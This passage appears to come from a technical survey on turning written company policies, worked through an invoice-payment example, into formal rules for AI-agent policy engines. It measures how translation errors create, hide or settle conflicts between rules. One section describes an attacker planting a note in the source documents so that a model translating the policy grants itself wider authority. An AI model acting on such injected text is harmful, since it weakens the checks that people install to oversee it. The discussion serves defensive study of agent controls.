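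Software outside the policy language can fill some of the gaps. In Mondl and colleagues' work with a medical-records agent, a program read the agent's history and passed Cedar true-or-false answers, such as whether the user had confirmed an entry or whether the entry duplicated an earlier one. To determine whether the user had asked for urgency, the program searched the user's messages for expressions such as "rush", "asap" and "life-threatening". The invoice company could handle R6 similarly, by looking up the month's software spending in its accounts.

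Each of these answers is itself a small translation, and a solver cannot check it. The solver receives a variable that may be true or false, with no information on whether "asap" in an email makes a call to the director urgent.

Extra data does not help with R1, since the engine still cannot cause a payment. Some engines can do more than allow or deny an action. In *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025), a rule can make the agent ask the user for confirmation or re-examine its plan, which would suit R2. But an event such as an attempted payment has to trigger the rule, so the engine does nothing if the agent forgets an invoice.

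### Conflicts that lose a rule in translation

Under the strict definition, the invoice rules have three conflicts, all involving R1, which has no encoding in Cedar or Dogwood. A checker that reads only the engine's code would therefore find none of them. It could find the overlap between R4 and R5, but the agent can follow both of those rules by waiting.

The conflicts still take effect, because R1 remains in the agent's prompt. For example, the engine blocks the furniture payment. The effect is harder to trace for the $12,000 invoice at 18:00. Suppose the engine enforces R3 by refusing the request for a sign-off. AWS documents that the session history records a refused action as an error, and that a condition looking for a response never matches an error. R2's exception therefore cannot apply, and the engine blocks this payment too. The log contains two correct refusals but no indication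 that the rules were impossible to follow together.

Mondl and colleagues' medical policy may contain a real example. One rule requires the agent to restate the patient's name and date of birth, or record number, before it writes to a record. A privacy rule tells the agent to avoid direct identifiers. Only the first rule is encoded in Cedar, because applying the second would take a program that judges the agent's wording. Whether the two rules conflict depends on what exceptions the privacy rule allows, but a checker working on the Cedar code would miss the possible conflict. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules, and five of the seven privacy rules have no Cedar encoding.

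AWS's tool at least shows which rules it leaves out. Before translating, it sets aside any rule that Dogwood cannot express, so that the rule doesn't become valid code that enforces something else. It lists these rules separately for the company to rewrite, move to another kind of control or leave to people. AWS's examples include a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest, which AWS recommends putting in the agent's instructions. That is sensible advice about enforcement, but the agent must then follow two sets of rules that no program has checked against each other.

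A company could avoid this by translating each rule twice, once for the engine and once for a solver. Solver formulas can express R1's range of payment dates and R6's running total, which the engine can't enforce. The company would then have to keep the two versions consistent with each other and with the English.

### How closely the translations match the prose

Datla and colleagues ran Policy-to-Tests on four documents, including part of the EU's AI Act and the US privacy rule for health records. It extracted 522 rules, or 427 after removing duplicates, for about $20 in total. They estimate that an experienced person would need five to eight minutes per rule.

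The researchers describe their results as close to human work, but the system came closer to that when finding rules than when filling in their fields. It found a matching rule for 55% of the passages that human annotators had marked in the AI Act, and for 71–76% of those in the other documents. The average similarity between its fields and the annotators' fields was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some of that gap may be harmless differences in wording. In a separate comparison, a newer model with an automatic judge and a repair step reached 0.39 overall and 0.43 for the conditions. Conditions determine when two rules apply at once, so a conflict checker would depend on some of the least reliable information.

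Rules can still be useful at this level of accuracy. Datla and colleagues added three of the health-privacy rules to an assistant as filters on its answers. The filters cut the share of answers that broke a rule from 34% to 5% across 60 prompts, some of which were disguised or built up in stages.

Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule policy for the medical-records agent and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate the same policy into Cedar, added some rules from the earlier researchers' tool code, and replayed recorded runs of the agent against the result. With the earlier safeguards, the 300 runs on ordinary tasks had not violated any of the 23 hand-coded rules. The Cedar version still blocked 167 of those runs, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to its wider coverage of the policy.

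The figure shows that the translated rules block more actions, but it doesn't show that they block the right ones. The agent tried to write to a record in 86 of the 300 runs, and Cedar blocked 85 of those attempts. A single rule against all writing would have blocked all 86. Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not whether the agent could still do its job, and they warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

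AutoCedar provides the most direct test of whether a translation preserves meaning. Vatsa and colleagues built 200 cases, each with a correct Cedar policy, and used a solver to check whether the translated policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one. AutoCedar's policy did so in 178 cases (89%). When the same model wrote Cedar directly, without the reviewed steps, its policy did so in 132 (66%). Three of AutoCedar's runs did not finish, and in the other 19 failures the code matched the approved reading of the prose, but that reading was wrong. A language model had written the prose from structured specifications, so the prose was more explicit than most company policies.

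The gap was wider with real requirements documents for a course-registration system, a conference-management system and a health-records system. Counting only the requests that each method's vocabulary could express, AutoCedar made the right decision on 268 of 270, and direct translation on 109 of 253.

AWS gives no accuracy figures for its Dogwood tool. Its documentation says the compiler can establish that a policy parses and uses names that exist, but the document's owner has to judge whether the policy has the intended meaning. To make that easier, the tool returns each piece of code next to the sentence it translates.

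### Checks for contradictions during translation

Policy-to-Tests has an optional solver check that turns the extracted rules into logical constraints and looks for rules with overlapping scope where one requires what another forbids. This is the modality conflict of the older classification. In principle the check covers duties such as R1, because the system isn't limited to rules an engine can enforce. It would catch the conflict between R1 and R5 only if the extraction represented "pay" as the same action in both, which is uncertain when the requirement field holds free English. Datla and colleagues measured the effects of the judge, the repair step and removing duplicates, but not of the solver check.

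Mondl and colleagues use two critics. One is a language model that compares the code with the original text. The other is a set of ordinary programs that look for errors of form, rules that can never apply, and contradictions, which they define as conflicts that make the set of rules impossible to satisfy. R4 and R5 pass this check because the agent can still pay any contractor whose bank details are old. The final policy also leaves few contradictions to find, because it consists of one rule that permits everything and a list of prohibitions that narrow it, and prohibitions cannot contradict one another in Cedar. Together, the prohibitions may block every way of doing a required task, but the code does not include the requirement.

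Vatsa and colleagues argue that a conflict between sentences should go back to a reviewer rather than be settled silently by Cedar's rule that prohibitions override permissions. AutoCedar combines each permission with all the prohibitions that limit it, and a solver checks whether any request would still be allowed. If none would, it reports a smallest set of conditions that cannot all be true at once.

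This detects a permission that the prohibitions cancel completely, but not one they cancel only in part. In the music app, band members may download "any track" and nobody may download a track under embargo. AutoCedar treats the embargo as a limit on everyone, so the prohibition overrides the permission for embargoed tracks. It reports no conflict, because band members can still download other tracks. It would treat R4 and R5 the same way. The reviewer approves this interpretation beforehand, so an attentive reviewer could object.

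AWS Greenlight, a service newer than Dogwood that was in preview in December 2026, compares rules with one another. None of the four steps that AWS describes for Dogwood authoring does this. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a team chooses source material such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds routes to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block.

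Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), adds that the solver checks the different orders in which an agent might call its tools and searches for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Moffett and Sloman's conflicts of duties are an example of such combinations.

Pogorelec reports no measurements of how many conflicts Greenlight finds or misses, or of how well its drafts match their sources. Dickson says AWS's documentation is frank about the assumptions behind each result. The analysis assumes that tools report their own work accurately, so the proof does not cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling, and some checks end without an answer. Since Greenlight acts by blocking tool calls, it presumably cannot handle a duty such as R1 any better than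 Cedar can.

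## How translation creates, hides and settles conflicts

A score such as AutoCedar's 89% is the share of translations that match the prose, and it does not measure how the other 11% would affect a search for conflicts. Some errors make the solver report a conflict that is not in the prose, and others make it miss one that is. A translator can also settle a real conflict by writing one rule so that the other overrides it, without anyone at the company knowing there was a choice.

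### Three effects of a translation error

Translation can create, hide or settle a conflict between R1 and R5. Suppose the translator writes 40 days instead of 14 in R5. A supplier changes its bank details on 1 June and has an approved invoice due on 1 July. Under the prose rule, the agent can pay from 15 June, but under the encoded rule it has to wait until 11 July, after the invoice is due, so the solver reports a false conflict.

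Now suppose the number is right, but R1 refers to an action called pay_invoice and R5 to one called transfer_funds. The solver has no information that these are the same act, so it satisfies both rules by making the first true and the second false. It therefore misses the conflict over the furniture invoice due on 10 June.

In the third case, the translator reads the two rules together and writes R1 as "pay every approved invoice by its due date unless R5 forbids it", as many people would. The solver correctly finds the encoded rules consistent. But the translator has decided that the supplier waits for payment, and the company should have made that decision. Someone may discover a missed conflict by noticing the two action names, but they would have to compare the encoding with the English rules to find a settled one.

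The direction of an error matters more than its size. In a given situation, let *Bᵢ* be the set of behaviours that satisfy rule *i*. The rules conflict in that situation when no behaviour belongs to every set:

*B*₁ ∩ *B*₂ ∩ … ∩ *Bₙ* = ∅

A translation error that makes a rule too strict shrinks the set of behaviours the rule allows. Rules that had no allowed behaviour in common still have none, so the solver finds every real conflict but may also report false ones. An error that makes a rule too loose enlarges the set, which can hide real conflicts but creates no false ones. Permissions exclude no behaviour, so under the strict definition an error in a permission matters only if it turns the permission into another kind of rule. If a checker also reports clashes between permissions and prohibitions, errors in a permission's conditions can affect its results too.

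False conflicts are the easiest of the three to deal with. The solver identifies the rules involved, so a reviewer can reread two sentences and dismiss the report, at least while such reports are few.

### "May" and "must"

Under R4, the agent may pay contractors on the day their invoice arrives. If the translator reads "may" as "must", R4 requires the payment to Mensah two days after the change of bank details, which R5 forbids. The encoded rules then conflict, although the prose rules do not under the strict definition, because the agent can wait. The misreading also requires the agent to pay contractors whose invoices nobody has approved.

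The reverse mistake does more damage. R1 is the only rule that requires a payment, and all three of the policy's strict conflicts involve it, so they all disappear if the translation turns R1 into a permission.

Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, describe a system that translates requirements documents into policies for an access-control engine from NIST, the US standards institute. The engine does not check whether anyone carries out a duty, so the system deliberately exports both "must" and "may" rules as permissions. An intermediate record keeps the difference, and a conflict checker would have to read that record instead of the exported file.

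The word "may" causes trouble because it can express a possibility ("payment may take three days") as well as a permission. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) translated a university's policies into constraints that software can check against the university's data. The model it used often mistook permissions for obligations, and the human labels needed correcting too. An audit moved 12 rules out of the permission class, reclassifying ten as obligations and two, which contained "may not", as prohibitions.

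On a set of lease contracts, the same model missed almost all permissions, because leases grant them in phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model took "shall" to mean a duty. That reading might be right for R4. If the handbook said that contractors "shall be entitled to" payment on the day of arrival, a contractor could reasonably claim that the company has to pay.

### Exceptions and scope

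If the translator drops "unless it is urgent" from R3, the rule becomes stricter. Suppose the company regards a payment due at midnight as urgent. The original rule then lets the agent call the finance director at 18:00 about the $12,000 invoice, but the encoded rule forbids the call, so the solver reports a false conflict among R1, R2 and R3.

Habib and colleagues give a simpler pair of rules: students can register, and students cannot register after registration closes. Without the condition, the two rules contradict each other. Their system stores conditions to prevent this, and reports an error only if a permission and a prohibition on the same access have the same condition. If the conditions differ, it gives a warning. This test is rough because different conditions can hold at the same time. R4 depends on when the invoice arrived and R5 on when the bank details changed, and both apply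 to Mensah.

Export can drop a condition that translation preserved. NIST's engine cannot check conditions, so the plain export grants 98 of the 715 permissions more widely than the policy does. A stricter export leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for other software to check. For R4, the plain export would let the agent pay contractors on any day, which exaggerates the overlap with R5. The stricter export would omit R4, which would hide the overlap.

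Sometimes the translator keeps every word but attaches a phrase to the wrong part of the sentence. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which describes an earlier system for the same engine, reports such an error in a sentence with two joined verbs. The error produced a false conflict between two sentences about a patient's identifier, one granting access and the other denying it. The system's contradiction check caught it, so false conflicts can help reveal mistranslations.

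Exceptions are also difficult for models that apply rules without translating them. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests models that judge conversations against written policies. At the second of its three difficulty levels, exceptions became the main source of error for most models.

Errors of scope are harder to notice. If the translator reads "anyone" in R5 as "any supplier", and the company's records list contractors separately, the rule no longer covers contractors. The solver finds no overlap between R4 and R5, and the agent pays Mensah two days after the change of bank details. With R5 translated correctly, an engine that gives prohibitions priority would have refused the payment. The misreading settles the conflict in R4's favour for every contractor, so a fraudster can get around R5 by posing as a contractor.

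Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, found related errors in Open Policy Agent code that compiles cleanly. A model may turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, or drop a qualifier such as "for their team". It may also translate a prohibition into only a default refusal. That code still blocks the action if the surrounding software checks only whether "allow" holds. But if someone later adds a broad permission, it takes effect because the code has no explicit prohibition to conflict with it.

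### Two names for one thing, and one name for two

Kaewsawee and colleagues list three ways a model can fail when writing formal constraints directly from policy text. It invents names missing from the organisation's data, it confuses obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and it chooses different names each time it runs. The first and third can produce the missed conflict between pay_invoice and transfer_funds. Suppose the company translates R1 in January and adds R5 in June. Each encoding may be faithful to its sentence, but the two share no action. Moffett and Sloman's scheduling and maintenance programs, which kept separate records of the same computer, had the same defect.

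The opposite error gives one name to two things. In R1, "approved" means that someone in the relevant department has accepted the invoice, and the director's sign-off in R2 is a separate step. A translator could take "approved" to mean that everyone whose agreement is necessary has given it:

approved = accepted by the department, and (amount ≤ $10,000 or signed by the director)

At 18:00, the $12,000 invoice is then not yet approved. R1 does not apply to it, so the agent can leave it unpaid without breaking any rule, and R1, R2 and R3 no longer conflict. The company may have meant this, which makes a mistranslation easy to overlook. If it did not, a supplier goes unpaid and the solver reports no conflict.

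### Vague words and units of time

The $12,000 invoice at 18:00 causes a conflict only if "urgent" has its narrow sense. The company didn't specify which sense it meant, so a translator that writes a test for the word makes that choice for the company.

If the translator leaves "urgent" as a true-or-false variable, two translations with no wrong numbers or missing clauses can still give different results, depending on who controls the variable. If urgency is treated as a fact about the situation, the solver sets it to false and reports a conflict. If it is treated as the agent's own judgement, the solver can set it to true whenever that helps, and R3 never prevents a call.

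A misread unit of time can create or hide conflicts. Suppose R6 means a calendar month, but the translator writes "the last 30 days". In the two cases below, each software invoice is for $3,000 and is due on the day someone approves it, so the agent cannot choose another date.

| Due dates | Calendar month | Last 30 days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June and 2 July | $3,000 in each month, no conflict | $6,000, conflict | False conflict |
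| 1 July and 31 July | $6,000, conflict | $3,000, because the window starts on 2 July | Missed conflict |

A translation can also start a duty at the wrong event. If R1 begins when an invoice arrives instead of when someone approves it, the agent has to pay unapproved invoices. The solver would then report a conflict with R5 over an unapproved invoice from a supplier with new bank details, even though the company would want to leave that invoice unpaid.

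### What the sentences leave out

Michael and colleagues ran into assumptions embedded in English in 1992, and these can still lead a solver to wrong results. Moffett and Sloman, who describe the finding, don't report how often such assumptions arise. The finding predates language models by decades, which suggests that the difficulty lies in moving from English to logic, whoever does the translating.

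One such assumption in R1 is that an invoice needs paying only once. Suppose the agent pays a furniture invoice on 20 May, the supplier changes its bank details on 1 June, and the invoice is due on 10 June. If the encoding requires a payment for every approved invoice that reaches its due date, R1 requires a second payment on 10 June, which R5 forbids. No human reader would see a conflict, because the supplier has already been paid. A language model could supply this missing fact and many others, but some of its additions will be guesses, such as the assumption that the finance director always signs when asked.

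Even a perfect translation reproduces whatever is wrong with the text. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, define a gap between the written policy and the one an organisation actually requires. Let π_spec(σ, *a*) be the written policy's answer, permit or deny, for action *a* in state σ, and let π_req(σ, *a*) be the required answer. The gap is the set of cases where they differ:

Gap = {(σ, *a*) : π_spec(σ, *a*) ≠ π_req(σ, *a*)}

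They looked for gaps in a customer-service benchmark by examining tasks that four leading models consistently failed, and found three kinds:

- **Unclear scope.** The airline's insurance gives a refund for cancellations for "health or weather reasons", but the benchmark's answer key also accepts a change of plans.
- **A missing exception.** The shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product, but the key allows an identical replacement if the item arrived broken.
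- **A false dependency.** The airline's policy offers compensation to customers who complain of a delay and want to change or cancel, but the key offers it for the delay alone.

Ten of the 164 tasks are affected. The answer key may be wrong on some of them, since an airline that writes "health or weather reasons" may well mean exactly that. Choi and colleagues treat the key as the true requirement so that they have something to test against.

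The invoice policy could have a gap of the second kind. Suppose the finance team has always released payments once someone confirms the new bank details by phone, but never wrote this down. A faithful encoding of R5 then conflicts with R1 over the furniture invoice. The team would call this a false alarm, although the conflict is in the text. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their checker may retain such pairs, where the rule writers intended an exception but didn't state it. If the translator guesses the exception and adds it, the checker no longer reports the conflict, so nothing prompts the team to correct the handbook.

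PolicyBank keeps notes on how to apply the policy to each tool and revises them when a developer corrects the agent. This closed up to 82% of the gap between the unaided agent and one with human clarifications. But the agent then follows notes that differ from the written policy, so a conflict checker that reads only the policy examines rules the agent no longer uses.

### How a repair step can settle a conflict

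Many translation systems return errors to the model for correction, and a contradiction can look like another error. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system for constraint problems stated in prose. When the solver finds the model's constraints contradictory, the system shows the model a minimal contradictory set. The model should correct or remove any constraint in the set that misstates the text. If all of them are faithful, it should leave them unchanged so that the system reports the problem as impossible.

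The second option preserves real conflicts. Without it, the model can finish only by weakening a rule until the solver's check passes. Given the furniture invoice, it could add an exception to R1, exempt approved invoices from R5, or delete either rule. Each repair would pass, although one leaves the supplier waiting and another pays a possible fraudster. Even with both options, the model decides whether the fault lies in its translation or in the policy. A company would learn of that decision only if the system kept the version the model replaced.

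### How often each kind of error occurs

The published rates come from quite different tests. Kaewsawee and colleagues used Mistral 7B, a small model, on 443 university rules. Habib and colleagues used a larger open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 714 sentences from requirements documents and made it fill in a fixed template. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy gave Claude a single prompt asking for finished code. Their figures come from very few cases.

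| Error | Rate | Usual effect on a conflict check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission read as an obligation | 22 of 75 permissions | False conflict | Kaewsawee and colleagues |
| Obligation given the wrong type | 18 of 308 obligations | Missed conflict | Kaewsawee and colleagues |
| Prohibition given the wrong type | 14 of 60 prohibitions | Missed conflict | Kaewsawee and colleagues |
| Name outside the organisation's vocabulary | 177 of 351 rules | Missed conflict | Kaewsawee and colleagues |
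| Permission or duty lost | 18 of 714 sentences | Missed conflict | Habib and colleagues |
| Duty given the wrong trigger | 7 of 714 sentences | Either | Habib and colleagues |
| Condition dropped | 4 of 714 sentences | False conflict | Habib and colleagues |
| Prohibition left out of the code | 5 of 8 prohibitions | Missed conflict | Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy |
| Ownership condition left out | 3 of 5 rules | False clash with a prohibition | Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy |
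| Status condition left out | 4 of 9 rules | False clash with a prohibition | Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy |

Several of the most common translation errors hide conflicts, so a short list of reported conflicts may reflect the translation more than the policy. Using a fixed list of permitted names cut the number of rules with the naming error from 177 to 47. Even 177 such rules would not necessarily hide half of all overlaps, since two rules can share the same invented name.

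Error counts also depend heavily on how the output is marked. *Text2NGAC* reports 7 errors in the same 714 sentences, but Habib and colleagues found 70 when they marked its output blind against the original text. By the same standard, their own system made 31 errors. They counted a name that was slightly too general or too specific as a minor problem, not an error, and minor problems alone affected nearly a fifth of their system's outputs. That may be a fair standard for access control, but a conflict checker that matches rules by name could miss an overlap because of a slightly wrong name.

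### How errors compound

A conflict involves at least two rules, and the translator has to get each of them right. In the audit of Yan and colleagues' pipeline, a human rater judged 95.0% of extracted rules and 93.8% of encodings faithful to the source. If errors at the two steps are independent, the chance that a rule survives both is

0.950 × 0.938 ≈ 0.89

and the chance that both rules in a pair survive is 0.89², or about 79%. For a joint conflict among three rules it is 71%. All six invoice rules would survive about half the time. In the 69-rule Manus prompt, seven or eight rules would contain an error, and they would affect about 480 of the 2,346 pairs.

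The audit covered 80 rules at each step, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower. If the rater's judgement of the encodings already took account of extraction errors, the first rate should be left out of the calculation, and a pair would survive 88% of the time. Some errors also don't change the result. For example, the furniture invoice would still conflict with R5 if the encoding used 15 days instead of 14.

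Assuming independence is probably too optimistic for the rules that matter most. Rules with exceptions, deadlines and several conditions are hard to translate, and they are also the ones likely to conflict in unexpected situations. Accuracy also varies by rule type. At the accuracy of Kaewsawee and colleagues' small model, translation would get both modalities right for 72% of pairs that combine an obligation with a prohibition, but for only 50% of pairs that combine a permission with a prohibition, such as R4 and R5.

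The audit also looked directly for missed conflicts. The rater examined 80 pairs that the pipeline had dismissed and confirmed no misses. That is encouraging, but the pipeline made more than 30,000 comparisons. If it had wrongly dismissed 1% of them, about 300 conflicts would have gone unreported, and a random sample of 80 would still contain no misses about 45% of the time.

### When a model writes the rules that govern it

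Surapani and colleagues say it is circular to use a language model to turn a task description into a formal grant of authority, because the model that receives the authority also writes the policy that limits it. Anyone who can manipulate the model's prompt may therefore get the authorization process itself to grant wider authority. In the invoice case, an attacker might add a note to the folder of source documents saying that contractors are exempt from checks on bank details. The translated version of R5 would then have the narrower scope, and the policy engine would enforce it as written.

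This problem can arise without an attacker. If a model reads "urgent" loosely when it acts, it will probably read it loosely when it translates. The engine then permits the calls the agent was already likely to make, and the company loses the independent check it installed the engine to provide.

Surapani and colleagues suggest that the system propose a scope in readable form, which the user can approve, narrow or reject without reading a policy language. They concede that this takes effort from the user and reduces the circularity without removing it. Approved templates for common tasks would need less attention but would fit fewer cases. They add that nobody has yet formalised any of these approaches with guarantees.

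Another response is to use a separate model to translate the rules and never show it the agent's emails or invoices. A compromised agent then cannot rewrite its own limits, although the two models may still misread a rule in the same way.

Reviewers catch some translation errors more easily than others. A reviewer who compares R1 with its encoding would probably notice an added "unless R5 forbids it". The reviewer could much more easily accept a definition of "approved" that includes the director's signature, because it looks like good practice. Most of AutoCedar's failures likewise came from readings that the reviewer had approved.

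## Checking that the formal rules mean what the prose meant

A mistranslated policy often contains no contradiction, so a search for conflicts may not expose the mistake. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, tested this with 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. They altered one requirement at a time, for example by reversing a rule about what the machine must do when its fluid is too cold. None of the 64 altered sets was contradictory, but comparing each altered formula with the original revealed 63 of the 64 changes.

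A company that has just translated its handbook has no correct formula to use in such a comparison. Four methods offer a substitute.

| Method | Input | Output | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A formal rule and its source sentence | The rule in English, and a judgement on whether the source states it | A wrong actor, action or number | A dropped condition, or a rule that nobody encoded |
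| Repeated translation | Several encodings of one sentence | "Equivalent", or a case on which two encodings differ | Slips in some of the encodings, and wording with two readings | A misreading that all the encodings share |
| Two different artifacts | One text, formalised in two different ways | A sequence of actions that one version allows and the other forbids | A step or condition missing from one version | A misreading behind both versions |
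| Verdicts on cases | A concrete case and the author's decision | A match or mismatch with the encoding's decision | A misreading that every translation shares | Errors that none of the cases touches |

### Turning the encoding back into prose

Habib and colleagues added back-translation to their translator for NIST's access-control engine. A program first uses a fixed template to turn each formal rule into an English sentence. A language model then receives that sentence, along with the source sentence and the two sentences preceding it in the source text, and checks whether the source states the rule. If the model finds a mismatch, a person reviews the rule.

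If the translator writes 40 days instead of 14 in R5, the template produces "The agent may not pay anyone whose bank details changed in the last 40 days", which plainly differs from the handbook. But if the translator drops "unless it is urgent" from R3, the template produces "The agent may not contact the finance director outside office hours". The handbook has the same rule up to the word "unless", so the model could easily accept this version.

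The check showed this weakness in the study, where it missed three of the four dropped conditions. Overall, it sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. Of the other 49, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. Habib and colleagues also inserted 650 errors on purpose, and the model caught 94.6% of them, but none of the six kinds they inserted was a dropped condition.

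If the translator leaves a rule out, there is nothing to turn back into English. Simple programs covered part of this gap by looking for sentences that contained a word such as "can" or "must" but yielded no permission, prohibition or duty. Omitted rules made up 18 of the 31 errors, and the check found 17 of them, mainly through these programs.

The model also flagged 15 of 58 supposedly correct obligations (26%), compared with 2.3% of correct permissions. Many of the 15 seem to be real mistakes in the reference policy. Even so, Habib and colleagues consider the check weakest on obligations, because it is hard to state an event and the response it requires in one clear sentence. In the invoice policy, this weakness affects R1, which is part of every strict conflict.

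A template puts formal rules into stiff English without inventing anything, whereas a language model writes more readable prose but can introduce mistakes. In *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026), a model wrote out policies of 8 to 22 formal rules as prose, and a second model scored the prose as 96–99.8% accurate. In the weaker cases, about a quarter of the rules fell short of a perfect score.

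Some systems also translate the new prose back into logic, so that a solver can compare the two encodings. When a round trip fails, the method in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) identifies which translation step went wrong and repairs only that step. All 64 of Hall and Eiers's dialysis requirements passed a round trip. For an infusion pump, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first, and the other nine passed after one repair.

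These scores are less reassuring than they look, because this round trip starts from the encoding. If R5's encoding wrongly contains 40 days, the prose generated from it will too, and so will the second encoding. The solver then correctly finds the two encodings equivalent, although neither matches the handbook.

### Translating several times and comparing the results

Another method is to translate the original sentence several times and ask a solver whether the encodings are equivalent. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be two encodings of one sentence, and let *B* be the background facts. The solver tests two formulas:

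*B* ∧ φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂

*B* ∧ φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁

If neither is satisfiable, the encodings allow exactly the same situations. Otherwise, the solver returns a situation that one allows and the other forbids.

Suppose one translation of R6 counts calendar months and another counts the last 30 days. Take two software payments, *x* dollars on day *p* and *y* dollars on a later day *q*, each within the limit on its own:

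- Calendar month: *x* + *y* ≤ 5,000, or *p* and *q* are in different months
- Last 30 days: *x* + *y* ≤ 5,000, or *q* − *p* ≥ 30

As an example of spending that only the calendar version allows, the solver might return $3,000 on 30 June and $3,000 on 2 July. Spending that only the 30-day version allows is much rarer, because the two payments have to be in the same month but 30 days apart. This is possible only on the first and last days of a 31-day month, such as 1 and 31 July. A tester who picked dates at random would seldom try that pair, but the solver can find it directly.

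The solver can't determine which version is right, but its example gives the company a question that the finance director can answer without knowing any logic. If the agent spent $3,000 on software on 30 June, may it spend another $3,000 on 2 July? A yes means the 30-day version is wrong, and a no means the calendar version is wrong.

Hall and Eiers had a model translate each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times. For 12 of them, the translations were not all equivalent. One recurring cause was ranges that share an endpoint. The document set one threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200.

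The comparison works only if every translation uses the same names, so Hall and Eiers put a fixed list of 85 variables into each prompt. Because every translation uses this list, the comparison can't reveal a badly chosen variable.

Once their system found an unclear requirement, a language model rewrote it until all the translations matched. This worked for all 12. The user could edit the result, but only after the model had chosen a reading. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes a system that leaves the choice to the user. The system turns the competing formulas back into prose, uses the differences to find the unclear phrase, and asks the user what it means. The user can also reply that the sentence was already clear.

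### What Amazon's near-zero error rate covers

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani et al., 2025) describes the system behind AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, the service that compares a chatbot's answers with company rules. The paper reports a "near-zero false positive rate", but that rate does not measure how often the system translates the rules correctly.

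The system translates the policy once. Three language models then each translate a customer's question and the chatbot's answer into logic, and a solver compares the three versions. At the strictest setting, the system approves an answer only if all three translations support the same claim and the claim follows from the policy.

In the main test, at that setting, the system wrongly approved 13 of the 519 invalid answers, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. The headline figure of 99.2% "soundness" is the share of all 1,566 decisions that were not wrongful approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. This system approved 163 of the 1,047 valid answers, or 15.6%.

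With a single translation of each answer, the system wrongly approved 22 answers and correctly approved 332. Requiring three models to agree therefore prevented nine wrong approvals but also 169 correct ones. Bayless and colleagues defend this tradeoff for regulated industries, where wrongly approving an answer is far worse than wrongly rejecting one.

The policies in that test were small and self-contained. The researchers also tried an airline's refund policy, using 62 test questions and statements. Without human review of the translated policy, the system approved 2 wrong answers and 11 of the 44 valid ones. After several person-hours of review and correction, it approved 20 of the 44 valid answers and no wrong ones. The reviewer had used some of these tests while making corrections, but about a third were new.

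That review also found a conflict that the translation had created. The airline's document opens with a rule that passengers who miss a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The translator encoded the opening rule without the exceptions. In a test about a passenger whom the airline had refused to let board, one encoded rule denied the refund and another granted it. The service returned "impossible" along with the two rules, which led the reviewer to the missing exception.

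### Building two different artifacts from one text

Translating the same rule a second time may produce the same mistakes. *MANTRA*, the system that builds tests for tool-using agents, has a model produce two different artifacts from the same part of a manual. The first describes the procedure by stating what must be true before the agent calls each tool and what the call changes. The second is a checklist for a particular task that lists which calls the agent must or must not make, and in what order.

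The solver searches for disagreements in both directions:

- It looks for a sequence of calls that passes the whole checklist but breaks a condition in the procedure. If there is one, the checklist may be too loose or the procedure too strict.
- For each item on the checklist, it looks for a sequence that the procedure allows and that fails only that item. If there is one, the item may be too strict.

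In one example, the checklist required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but did not specify the order. The solver returned a sequence with the assignment first, which the procedure did not allow. The system then added the missing order to the checklist.

A language model decides which artifact to change, and a program makes the edit. The system generated 703 test cases across six manuals, with up to five rounds of repair, and the final benchmark contains 285 of these cases. The researchers inspected every case that passed the automatic checks and found none in which the model had invented the same thing in both artifacts. That is encouraging, although they were checking their own system and GPT-5.4 had written both artifacts. They did not review the cases with unresolved disagreements, so we don't know how many of those involved a real misreading. The solver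 only considered sequences of up to 16 calls.

A company that translates each rule once for its policy engine and once for a solver already has two versions to compare. It could search for a payment that the engine's version of R5 allows but the solver's version forbids. If the engine's code covers only the pay_invoice tool, for example, the search could find a refund to a customer whose bank details changed yesterday.

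### Asking the author about concrete cases

The rule's author can catch a misreading that every translation shares, but may not be able to read a formula. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, therefore turn disagreements between encodings into short stories. Nine language models each encoded ten provisions of EU law. Of the 304 pairs of encodings with enough in common to compare, about half gave different results in at least one case. Encodings with similar structures disagreed about as often as others. A solver listed the cases where the encodings disagreed, and a model turned 148 representative cases into stories that each end in a question.

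In one story, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. The EU's AI Act prohibits the system under four of the encodings but not under four others. The encodings differ on whether an exception for law enforcement also requires lawfully acquired data. The European Commission's guidelines and civil-society groups differ on this too, so retranslating the rule could not have settled the question.

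Another story, about a gym's liability clause, revealed that one model had required both of two conditions when either was enough. But the comparison could not reveal a second error in the same provision, because an encoding on the other side of the disagreement also contained it.

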